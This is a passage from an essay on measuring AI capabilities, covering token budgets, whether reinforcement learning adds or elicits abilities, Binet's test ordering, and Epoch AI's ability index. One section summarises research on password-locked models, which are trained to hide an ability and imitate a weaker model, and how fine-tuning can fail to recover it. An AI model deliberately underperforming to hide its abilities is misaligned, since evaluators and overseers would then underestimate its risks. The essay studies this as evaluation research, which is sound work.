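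Still, it explains why a cap does not lower all scores evenly. Suppose, in another invented example, that a model uses a million tokens for each hour a task would take a person. Under a cap of 2.5 million, the model has enough tokens to finish a thirty-minute or two-hour task, but it would run out partway through a four-hour task, however capable it is. It would appear to handle short tasks and fail long ones, which looks like a limit on ability.

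In AISI's tests, no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. Six of AISI's shorter cyber tasks would take an expert at least eight hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time under a cap of 2.5 million tokens, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, solved all six every time even with the cap. Long tasks can evidently require fewer tokens as models improve, so an evaluator can't tell just from how long a task takes a human whether a cap was too tight.

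Raising the token budget has a large effect on summary figures. AISI often reports a model's time horizon, which here means the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes 80 percent of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about four hours. For the best models, the horizon rose from about two hours to 14. The 14-hour figure needs some caution, because AISI said in May 2026 that the longest task in this set took 12 hours.

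AISI still keeps the cap of 2.5 million tokens when it compares models over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says that the cap "understates what frontier models can do". Without it, the best models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon, and results from different years would come from different conditions. Keeping the cap is reasonable as long as readers treat the result as a comparison under that cap.

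Newer models tend to gain more from a larger token budget, so a low cap reduces their scores more than those of older models. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports, based on AISI's charts, that the time horizon of the best models doubles every 40 to 50 days with 50 million tokens and every 67 to 91 days with 2.5 million.

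### Where extra effort adds little

Scores on HealthBench show the clearest plateau in AISI's results. All six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens, and budgets hundreds of times larger added 0.3 points. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack. A model giving medical advice has no comparable test to run. McFadyen and colleagues mention other possible causes of the plateau, including gaps in what the models know, a grader that can't distinguish between good answers, and an unsuitable scaffold.

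Even this plateau applies to only one way of using tokens. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter, independent runs that had the same total budget. On HealthBench, they counted an answer as a success if it scored above the median. One long run succeeded 50 percent of the time, while at least one of ten short runs succeeded 78 percent of the time. This is fairly weak evidence of ability, because the grader picked out the best answer and a patient would have no grader to do that.

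Ten short runs also raised the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 42 to 61 percent. On FrontierMath it rose by less than three points, and the three newest models tested did slightly worse than with one long run, probably because a tenth of the budget was too little for the harder problems. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four AI agents with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and found that they kept improving, but that the gain from each tenfold increase eventually fell below what separate attempts would have given. So a single run that has levelled off is poor evidence that the model can't score higher.

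More reasoning can even lower a score. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), two fairly small open models worked on 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, with up to 16,000 tokens each. Both were most accurate at about 12,000 tokens and less accurate beyond that.

Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, suggests why some models stop improving early. The first reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, seem to have improved only up to about the amount of reasoning they had used on a task in training. Some newer models keep improving well past that amount. Outsiders can't easily check this, because AI companies rarely publish how much reasoning their models did in training.

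The explanation fits what AISI and Irregular saw in cyber tasks, where a bigger budget rarely changed the results until about November 2025. It also fits *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, which finds that models of every period reach a plateau, but newer models reach it at a larger budget. An evaluator who found a plateau in 2024 therefore has no good reason to use the same budget on a model from 2026.

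### The price of finding out

A single run is often cheap. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a run on a cyber task cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, though some of Irregular's hardest tasks cost nearly $100. But repeated runs add up. Running each of 70 tasks ten times at $10 a run would cost $7,000 for one model under one set of conditions. Testing every combination of three scaffolds and two prompts would raise that to $42,000.

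Much of this money goes on failed runs. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the typical failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as much text as the typical successful one, because failing models kept going. The choice of scaffold affects cost more than it affects scores. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens for each task it solved in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another. Liu and Han found that the most expensive scaffold could cost three to four times as much as the cheapest for the same model.

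Irregular proposes dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. If an attempt costs $10 and succeeds 2 percent of the time, a success costs $500 on average. That might be worth paying for a mathematical proof but not for a routine repair. As the budget per attempt grows, the cost per success usually falls at first because more attempts succeed. It then rises because the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible choice in practice, but it isn't necessarily the one that gives the highest score.

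AISI has also tried to save money with a tool, described in its *Optimal stopping*, that ends the repeated runs of a task once the estimated score is precise enough. In tests on public benchmarks, the tool cut the number of planned runs by 57 to 97 percent without affecting the estimates. To avoid missing rare successes, AISI set the tool to collect more data whenever the estimated success rate is below 1 percent.

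## Does further training add an ability or bring out one already there?

The higher scores in the previous section all came from models that nobody had retrained. Further training changes a model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output, so a better score afterwards is harder to interpret. The training may have brought out something the model could already do, which would mean the earlier score was too low. But if it taught the model something new, the earlier score could have been accurate at the time.

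### What could be innate in a model

Binet hoped to separate natural intelligence from instruction. With a model, it isn't obvious where instruction begins.

"Innate capacity" could mean whatever the model's design allows. Before any training, a language model's parameters are random and it produces gibberish, but with suitable training it could learn a great deal. Test scores reveal very little about capacity in this sense, because they also depend on what the model has learned.

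Researchers more often start from the base model, which has been trained on large amounts of text but has had no further training. This is convenient, but the base model learned everything useful it can do from that text. A third option is to count whatever a small amount of further training can bring out. That is probably closest to what an evaluator wants to know, but someone has to decide how much training counts as small.

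In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its design and parameters. On this view, fine-tuning (further training, usually on a fairly small set of examples) produces a different model, so the new model's success doesn't directly show what the old one could do. They add that fine-tuning and training differ only in degree. If fine-tuning needs very little computing power to produce an ability, they count this as indirect evidence that the original model had it.

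### Performance and competence

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface. They apparently expect things to fall, and drop toys because they can't control their hands well.

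Removing an obstacle can also provide evidence that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but not the grammar. This made it more likely that he lacked the competence for language, not just the vocal tract for speech.

Firestone recommends three ways to compare people and machines more fairly: give the machine human limitations, give people the machine's limitations, or give each a version of the task that suits it. For example, image classifiers confidently labelled certain meaningless patterns as "crossword puzzle" or "armadillo". This looked bizarre until researchers made people choose from a similarly restricted list, and people tended to pick the machine's label more often than chance would predict.

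Firestone also discusses image classifiers, many of which labelled a picture of a cat with elephant skin an elephant because they relied on texture. When researchers trained networks on pictures in which texture didn't help, these networks classified by shape. Firestone concludes that the networks had been able to use shape all along, but their training hadn't required it. This is true of the design, which can learn to use shape. But the result doesn't show that a network trained on ordinary photographs could already classify by shape, because the retrained networks had different parameters.

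Firestone also gives a case where the failure seems deep. Nine image networks did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Poor eyesight, a restricted list of labels and an unsuitable task could not explain the difference. But it is risky to infer from this what the networks' design lacks. Some researchers had suggested that visual reasoning requires feedback, in which later stages of processing influence earlier ones. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, found that feedback might not be necessary.

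### What a model would do if it tried

Harding and Sharadin's definition of a capability is roughly that a model can do something if, under some set of conditions, it would reliably succeed whenever it tried. The conditions include the prompt and how the software picks each word of the answer. Trying, in this sense, does not require a mind, and a model counts as trying to add if its output changes when the numbers change and stays the same when only the wording changes.

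If a model answers "What is 23 + 34?" with 57, it may be adding. But if the prompt also included an instruction to output 57 whatever the question, the right answer is a coincidence. Changing 23 to 24 would show this, because the model would still answer 57. Changing the questions can also identify a model that has memorised the answers to a benchmark, since it will fail on similar questions it has not seen.

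To apply the definition, an evaluator asks many questions under several sets of conditions and discards the answers where the model wasn't trying. If the model reliably succeeds on the rest under at least one set of conditions, it has the capability. This distinguishes a model that can't do a task from one that refuses to. Developers often train models to refuse harmful requests, and Harding and Sharadin argue that such training mostly makes a model less likely to try, while leaving its ability intact.

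They also discuss a difficult case for their definition. Suppose training worked so well that no prompt could ever get a model to attempt hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet it seems odd to say that it can produce hate speech. They suggest requiring that some action that would lead to the result be practically available to the model. For a language model, this means having a reasonable chance of producing that action.

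Harding and Sharadin's definition requires a model to succeed reliably. If a model solves a problem once in 500 attempts, the definition implies that it can't solve that problem, at least under those conditions, and that training which makes it succeed most of the time gives it a new ability. Other researchers count the single success as proof that the ability was already there.

### Base models with many attempts

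Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem several times, the program marks the final answers, and the training makes successful responses more likely. Nobody has to show the model a solution. Many researchers believed that models trained this way could discover new ways of reasoning, much as game-playing programs had discovered new strategies for Go.

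Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at the same problems before and after reinforcement learning. They used a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts gives the right answer. For mathematics, they used six benchmarks and base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Both versions of a model got the same prompt, with no worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens.

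The trained versions did better with one attempt at each problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models overtook them on every benchmark. With 128 attempts, the largest base model solved about 9 percent more problems than its trained version on Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and in visual problems, where the starting models had usually received some further training already.

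An invented example shows how the curves can cross. A base model has a 5 percent chance on each of ten problems. After training, it has a 90 percent chance on eight of them and no chance on the other two. The formula for repeated attempts gives these averages:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 72% |
| 10 | 40% | 80% |
| 100 | 99% | 80% |

The trained model is far more useful to anyone who wants one good answer, but it can no longer solve two problems that the base model occasionally could. Yue and colleagues saw something similar. As training went on, the success rate in one attempt at the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share of those problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

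They also found that the base model solved nearly all the problems its trained version solved on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. For only two problems, they measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions, and found that those solutions were typical of what the base model already produced.

Yue and colleagues concluded that current methods of this kind make a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already reach, and that its reasoning ability remains bounded by the base model's. They left open whether much more training could get past that boundary. They also tested distillation, in which a model learns from reasoning written by a stronger model. By contrast, the distilled model scored well above its base model however many attempts both had.

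The claim that the base model sets a boundary depends on the number of attempts. As Yue and colleagues acknowledge, even a program that picks tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution. Their result is interesting because their base models needed 128 or 1,024 attempts, which someone could realistically run. But the boundary would change with ten attempts or a million.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

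A model can also reach a right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 percent of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the right answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, the grade-school benchmark, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME 2024, it had one for five of six, not counting an ambiguous case. This is decent evidence that the base model was doing more than guessing, though six problems is a very small sample.

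Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, checked the reasoning on a much larger scale. They had a small AI model read each solution several times and counted an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a trained version that Yue and colleagues had also tested.

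When Wen and colleagues judged attempts only by their final answers, the base model caught up with the trained one, as before. When they also required sound reasoning, the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is more convincing because those problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. On two easier benchmarks, training made less difference because the base model soon found sound solutions too. On Minerva, training didn't help, probably because it covered only mathematics problems with whole-number answers, while Minerva has many physics problems and less restricted answer formats.

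It may seem surprising that training can improve reasoning when the reward depends only on the answer. Wen and colleagues explain this with some simple algebra. Let p be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning leads to a right answer, and β the chance that unsound reasoning does. The average reward is then

μ = pα + (1 − p)β

The training strengthens responses that score above this average. Sound reasoning scores (1 − p)(α − β) above it, and unsound reasoning scores p(α − β) below it. If p is 0.2, α is 0.9 and β is 0.3, the average is 0.42. Sound reasoning is then 0.48 above average and unsound reasoning 0.12 below, so sound reasoning becomes more common. This works as long as α is larger than β. Wen and colleagues concede that it can fail if a model has a bad habit that happens to give right answers. In their own training run, the model learned to answer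 most of the easier training problems correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those solutions still contained flawed reasoning.

Wen and colleagues' results weaken Yue's conclusion for hard mathematics but don't refute it. The AI judge makes mistakes, though they checked some of its hardest decisions by hand, and a base model that is behind at 1,024 attempts might catch up at 10,000. Luck is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a guess will hardly ever pass a full set of unit tests. But the programming evidence is mixed too, since Wen and colleagues cite another team whose trained model kept its lead over the base model on a programming benchmark.

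### Longer training and the results of 2026

The models Yue and colleagues tested may not have trained for long enough. ProRL, a 2025 paper that Wen and colleagues discuss, reported new patterns of reasoning after prolonged training. It suggested that earlier experiments had covered only one subject and stopped before the models had really begun to explore. According to Wen and colleagues, it also acknowledged a loss on pass@k.

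*Ring-Zero* (2026) describes the training of a model with a trillion parameters, far larger than those in most earlier studies. The share of problems the model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then levelled off, while its success rate in one attempt kept rising. So training first widened the range of problems the model solved and later made it more reliable within that range. *Ring-Zero* counts the first phase as an expansion but attributes it to patterns that had been "dormant" in the base model, which implies that they were in some sense already there.

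Results from a much smaller model fit Yue's account better. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) picked out 29 GSM8K problems that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved 23.5 percent of them in one random attempt and all 29 within 64 attempts. Most of the gain from short training came from better answer formatting, though longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

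Some of the reported crossings between base and trained models may be artefacts. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) points out that base models tend to ramble, so a tight token limit cuts off more of their answers and can create or hide a crossing. It also argues for comparing the two models problem by problem instead of as two separate curves. *What Broke & Why* (2026) summed up its own test as "RL sharpens. It does not expand," but the test had only 30 problems, so one problem could move a score by more than three points.

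Two other papers report that training did expand what a model could do. In *KARL* (2026), a model trained as an agent for knowledge tasks scored higher with the best of two attempts than its base model did with the best of sixteen. This is a large practical improvement, but sixteen attempts are too few to show that the base model lacked the ability. A model with a 1 percent chance of success on each attempt would succeed at least once in sixteen attempts only about 15 percent of the time.

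The other paper, *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), applied reinforcement learning directly to a model from the first stage of training, and the model's results improved whether it had one attempt at each question or 32. The paper suggests that other studies saw no expansion because their models had already seen solutions to the same questions. That can't be the whole explanation, since Yue and colleagues also started from base models in their mathematics experiments.

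This kind of training is likely to struggle on problems beyond the base model's reach, because the usual method compares several attempts at the same problem, and if all of them fail, there is no success to reinforce. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) similarly proves that, in a simplified setting, a base model that rarely picks the right step can get stuck on a worse strategy. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a well-chosen sequence of training problems can get a model past this obstacle.

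Making a model more reliable may also make it worse at some problems. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves, again for a simplified model, that once a model's strategies have become specialised, any training step that raises its average success rate on a single attempt must make some problem harder for it. The invented example above has the same trade-off, with two problems lost in exchange for eight.

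### Hiding an ability and getting it back

The dispute is hard to settle partly because nobody knows beforehand what a base model can do. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by hiding abilities they knew were there. They trained models to do a task well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Then they trained the models again, without the password, to see how much of the ability came back.

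When the task required a long answer, such as a program or a solution to a mathematics problem, training on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each answer gives the model less to learn from.

The recovery also spread to tasks the demonstrations did not cover. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics restored performance in the others. When Greenblatt and colleagues locked one model on both mathematics and programming, demonstrations of one usually helped to restore the other, even when the two had different passwords. The results were more uneven among the multiple-choice subjects.

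Greenblatt and colleagues also found several ways for recovery to fail:

- Demonstrations from a weak model, Llama 7B, raised the locked models above Llama's own level but often left them far below what they could do with the password.
- When the task was to explain the mistake in a piece of code, good demonstrations never restored full performance. The model probably could not imitate them well.
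- Reinforcement learning without demonstrations recovered most of the hidden ability in programming. It did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated such a poor one that it rarely stumbled on a good solution.
- Demonstrations from a subject that the researchers had not locked did little to restore the ones they had.

The first failure is the most worrying for an evaluator. If a model is better at a task than the people or models that wrote the demonstrations, training on those demonstrations may bring out only part of its ability, so its score after training is still a lower bound on what it can do.

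Hidden abilities may also be harder to recover in real cases than in these experiments. In most of them, Greenblatt and colleagues trained the models on good answers to the same task on which they hid the ability, which may have made it unusually easy to recover. In a simpler task with very small models, they hid an ability either after the model had learned it or from the start of training. Recovery took two to four times as much data in the second case, though still not much.

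### How many examples, and how far they carry

These experiments suggest a way to tell whether training taught a model an ability or brought out one it already had. One correct program can't contain the knowledge needed to write hundreds of different ones. If a model improves at programming in general after training on that program, it must have had most of the knowledge already. If it needs thousands of examples and improves only on very similar problems, the training more likely taught it something new.

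*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) tries to make this distinction precise by measuring, in bits, how much information about a task training stores in the model's parameters. Training should store few bits when it brings out an existing ability and more when it teaches a new one. The paper also notes that, before training, a model with a hidden ability can get exactly the same score as a model without it.

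The number of examples is an imperfect guide to whether training added an ability or brought one out. A model might learn the meaning of an invented word from one example, and that would be teaching, because the word did not exist before. Greenblatt's multiple-choice models needed hundreds of examples to recover an ability they already had. So the number has to be judged against how much there is to learn. Poor transfer is ambiguous too, since demonstrations from subjects that Greenblatt and colleagues had not locked did not bring back abilities the models still had.

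Training also blurs the line when it makes a model more reliable at things it could already do. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right 70 percent of the time, it completes the whole task in about 3 percent of attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 95 percent, it completes the task in about 60 percent of attempts. The model may have learned no new kind of step, but it can now do a task that it almost always failed before. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) studies this by training models only on single steps and testing them on combinations they had not seen. It concludes that such training may add no new knowledge and still produce "a genuinely new capability through reliable composition".

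Yue and colleagues could reply that the base model would also have completed the ten steps now and then. Both descriptions are accurate, and the choice between them mostly depends on how reliably a model has to succeed before its success counts as an ability. Harding and Sharadin suggest a more practical approach, measuring how much computing power fine-tuning needs to bring the ability out. An evaluator could report this figure next to the original score without deciding whether the ability was old or new. It would be especially useful for dangerous abilities, because people with few resources may be able to bring out an ability that needs only a little training.

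## Does failing easier tasks mean that harder ones are out of reach?

An evaluator who sees a model fail school geometry may decide not to spend money testing it on research mathematics. That makes sense only if tasks form a single order of difficulty, so that failing one task makes success on harder ones very unlikely. Binet and Simon's scale depended on such an order, and in 1908 they checked whether individual children followed it.

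### Seventy children without a reversal

Binet and Simon searched the answers of 70 children for any child who missed the level of one age but reached that of a higher age. A child missed a level by failing more than one of its tests, so a child who failed two of the tests for age eight but only one of those for age nine would have counted. They found no such case and concluded that it must be very rare.

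The check could have failed, because Binet and Simon had placed each test at the age where most children passed it, which gives an order for the average child but not necessarily for each child. But the sample had only 70 children. Even if 4 percent of all children had reversed levels, a sample that size would include none of them about 6 percent of the time.

Results on single tests were much less orderly. René T. failed the coin test for age seven and then passed eight harder tests. Ten nine-year-olds failed six of 50 attempts at tests for their own age but passed 36 of 50 at tests for age ten. Binet and Simon wrote that they had never found a test that marked the limit for every child, with successes before it and failures after it, and did not believe one existed. The order of difficulty varied from child to child.

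They suggested two reasons. Faculties such as memory develop unevenly, so a child may be ahead in one and behind in another. Attention also varies, and a moment of boredom can make a child fail a test. They therefore thought it "chimerical and absurd" to judge a child's intelligence on any single test. Adding up many tests reduces both effects, which is probably why whole levels stayed in order when single tests did not.

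A few children did not fit even then. One six-year-old girl failed two tests for age four, four for age five and five for age six, and Binet and Simon hardly knew where to place her. She had a very weak memory and had reportedly suffered epileptic attacks. They added that such exceptions usually occur in abnormal cases, which is a serious qualification because the scale was meant for examining children who might be abnormal.

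### Ranking without measuring

An order of difficulty can show which of two children is ahead, but showing by how much requires a unit. In 1905 Binet wrote that his scale does not, properly speaking, measure intelligence, because "intellectual qualities are not superposable", meaning that they cannot be laid on top of one another. A carpenter can measure a table by laying the same ruler along it several times, but Binet had no unit of intelligence that he could repeat in this way. He called his scale a classification, though one that would serve as a measure in practice.

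The psychologist Joel Michell has tried to work out what Binet meant by "a hierarchy among diverse intelligences." In *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders* (2012), he reports that Terman underlined the phrase in his own copy and wrote "meaning?" next to it. Michell connects the phrase to a French dispute about whether sensations could be measured. The mathematician Jules Tannery had argued that a sensation of heat changes in kind as it grows stronger, for instance by becoming painful, so a strong sensation is not simply a larger amount of a weak one. Michell has no direct evidence that Binet was drawing on this dispute, but Binet was an experimental psychologist in Paris and very likely knew of it.

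Michell uses the term "heterogeneous order" for things that have a definite order but no common unit for measuring the steps between them. An example from Kant is the series animal, vertebrate, mammal, primate, human. Each term falls under the one before it, so the order is clear, but it makes no sense to ask whether the step from mammal to primate is bigger than the step from primate to human.

According to Michell, mental abilities are like this too. Each harder question on a mathematics test requires different knowledge or a different skill, so the steps between questions differ in kind. If so, teaching that helps pupils at one level may not help pupils at another, and a list of what pupils can do would describe them better than a number.

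One can object that ice, water and steam also differ in kind, while temperature rises in equal units throughout. Test answers might similarly change in kind while some underlying ability increases smoothly. Michell discusses the water example, but replies in effect that anyone who claims to have measured an ability has to show that it is a quantity, as temperature is. That seems right, but it is weaker than Michell's claim that abilities cannot be quantities at all.

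Michell also describes a case in which failing an easy question does rule out answering a harder one. This happens when each question requires everything the easier questions require, plus something more, which psychologists call a Guttman scale. For example, a pupil who cannot subtract cannot do long division by the usual method. To rule out the harder task, an evaluator has to know that it depends on the easier one and that the pupil or model has no other way of doing it. It is not enough to know that most people find division harder than subtraction.

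### What people find hard and what models find hard

Binet and Simon ordered their tests by difficulty after trying them on children, and parts of the order surprised them. They would not have guessed that a child who can repeat three digits at age four cannot repeat five until age seven. People's guesses about which tasks will be difficult for models are at least as likely to be wrong.

In 2024 Lexin Zhou and colleagues reported in Nature that several families of language models generally did worse on questions that people found harder, in tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions. But the models, including the larger and more heavily trained ones, still made mistakes on even the easiest questions. Those models are now old, so their error rates are a poor guide to current systems. Even so, the study illustrates how a model can fail an easy question and pass a hard one despite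 a strong average relationship between human difficulty and model performance.

Models released in 2026 still have very uneven abilities. GPT-6 Astra has solved nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4, while OpenAI reports that it scores 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. Percentages on different tests are not directly comparable. But many people who could do a good share of ordinary computer work could not start on a Tier 4 problem, so a person with Astra's two scores would be very unusual.

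Epoch AI also tested models on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Yet the same models' results in mathematics would be hard to explain if they could not do more demanding intellectual work. Such uneven ability is usually called "jagged". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that the writer Ethan Mollick called Claude Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

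### How an ability index works

Despite this unevenness, it is possible to put models on a single scale and predict many of their scores fairly well. The method comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed partly to compare students who had taken different exams. It gives each test-taker an ability and each task a difficulty, in the same units. The chance of success then depends on the difference between them:

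P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the task's difficulty, and α is the slope, which determines how quickly the chance of success changes with ability. When C equals D, the chance is 50 percent. If a model's ability is two units below a task's difficulty and the slope is 1, the chance is 1 / (1 + e²), or about 12 percent.

| Ability minus difficulty (slope 1) | Chance of success |
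|---|---|
| 2 | 88% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 0 | 50% |
| −1 | 27% |
| −2 | 12% |
| −4 | 1.8% |
| −6 | 0.2% |

The formula always gives a chance of success above zero, so an ability score alone cannot show that a task is out of reach. But that is only because of the curve the testers chose, and it is not evidence that a weak model would eventually solve every task.

The formula also allows for cases like René's. A model fails a task one unit below its ability 27 percent of the time and passes a task one unit above it 27 percent of the time. If the results are independent, it will fail the easier task and pass the harder one about 7 percent of the time. Some reversals are therefore luck, and an evaluator needs repeated attempts to tell them apart from a real gap in what the model can do.

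The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Gringras and Salahshoor used in their audit, applies this formula to whole benchmarks, so P becomes the percentage score instead of the chance of solving one task. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) explain the original method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. A computer then adjusted every ability, difficulty and slope until the formula's predictions were as close as possible to the actual scores.

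The gaps in the data are manageable because the benchmarks overlap. Suppose all slopes are 1, and model M scores 50 percent on benchmark X and 12 percent on benchmark Y. Then Y must be two units harder than X. If model N has been tested only on Y and scores 50 percent, it is two units more able than M, and the formula predicts that it would score about 88 percent on X.

The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and calculates a range of plausible values for every other model. The scale has no maximum. According to Epoch AI, it is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Michell's objection applies to this claim. Someone could stretch the top of the scale, adjust the curves to match, and get exactly the same predicted scores. The data support the scale's ordering of the models much better than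 the claim that its steps are equal.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 at its release, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). In November 2026 Epoch's newsletter gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it soon afterwards. The newsletter also listed GPT-6 Astra at 169, three points above its value at release. Epoch estimates all the values together, so new results can change a model's value even if nobody has retested it.

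### One general ability or several

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call whatever these tests have in common the general factor. Epoch AI compares its index to an IQ test, saying that both are meant to capture a broad ability useful for many tasks.

There is decent evidence that models' scores have something like this in common. Ho and colleagues found that a single ability number for each model accounted for an average of 71 percent of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81 percent on those with more than 40. These figures somewhat overstate the fit, because the researchers estimated the abilities from the same scores.

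A better test is whether the number predicts something not used to calculate it. Ho and colleagues compared it with the time horizons METR had measured for some of the models. They fitted the relationship on about 60 percent of those models and checked it on the others. The ability number accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. GPQA-Diamond alone accounted for 75 percent, and the median among 18 single benchmarks was 62 percent. Some benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, predicted worse than guessing the average for every model. Combining many benchmarks evidently gives a better idea of a model's ability than most single benchmarks do.

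But this does not show that models have one underlying ability. Among children aged three to twelve, vocabulary rises with shoe size because both increase with age. Similarly, newer models have generally had more training and better methods than older ones, so they do better at nearly everything. A sample ranging from weak models of 2023 to the best of 2025 would therefore produce a strong general factor even if mathematics, programming and vision had little to do with each other.

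One way round this problem is to compare models with almost the same index value. Epoch AI has published the index values and scores of many models on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. These three are practically equal on the index:

| Model and setting | Index | OTIS Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 138.59 | 40% |
| o3-mini (medium effort) | 138.58 | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025 preview) | 138.57 | 73% |

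Someone who knew only the index would have predicted the same score for all three. Predictions from the index can even get the order badly wrong. Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, a very small model, is almost ten points below MPT-7B on the index, yet it scored 35 percent on GSM8K's grade-school problems and MPT-7B scored 9 percent. In the same data, giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64,000 tokens for reasoning raises its score on OTIS Mock AIME from 22 to 58 percent and its index value by three points. An index value therefore describes a model in a particular setting, much as a score on a single benchmark does.

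Some of these differences follow a pattern. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models tended to beat their predicted scores in programming and fall short of them on a benchmark that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to beat theirs on the image benchmark. They also cite Greg Burnham's analysis of nearly the same data, in which two dimensions explained most of the variation. The first was close to the general index. Burnham called the second "Claudiness" because it combined strong programming with weak vision and mathematics. The companies may be training their models for different things.

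Epoch now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cyber tasks. Astra was ahead overall and in mathematics, where Lee gives it 170, but behind in software engineering, where he gives it 164 and Fable 5.1 167. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, may have the same strengths and weaknesses. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks in eleven fields, from chip design to law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, though they call it bad at software engineering.

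The general factor also depends on which benchmarks go into the index. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks probably lean toward mathematics and reasoning, and that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. With more benchmarks on images or computer use, the same models could rank differently. The evidence supports a broad tendency for models that are better at one thing to be better at others, but individual results can differ from that pattern by ten or twenty percentage points, and sometimes more. The tendency is quite useful for comparing models several years apart, but much less useful for deciding whether a particular model can do a particular job.

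### Predicting an untried task

If other models have already been tested on a benchmark, the index gives a reasonable first guess at the score of a model that has not been tested on it. But a model rated below the benchmark's difficulty will not necessarily fail. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty of 145.4 but different slopes. A model at 140 should score about 39 percent on WeirdML and 25 percent on ARC-AGI. Going from 20 to 80 percent takes a gain of about 35 index points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI.

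The guess is least reliable for the tasks that people are most likely to call out of reach. If nearly every model scores close to zero, the scores give little information about how difficult the benchmark is. Suppose a benchmark has 48 equally hard problems and a slope of 1. A model four units below the difficulty has a 1.8 percent chance on each problem and will solve none of them about 42 percent of the time. A model seven units below will solve none about 96 percent of the time. Either model could score zero, but the first may need only a modest improvement to start solving problems. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest and hardest benchmarks, largely for this reason.

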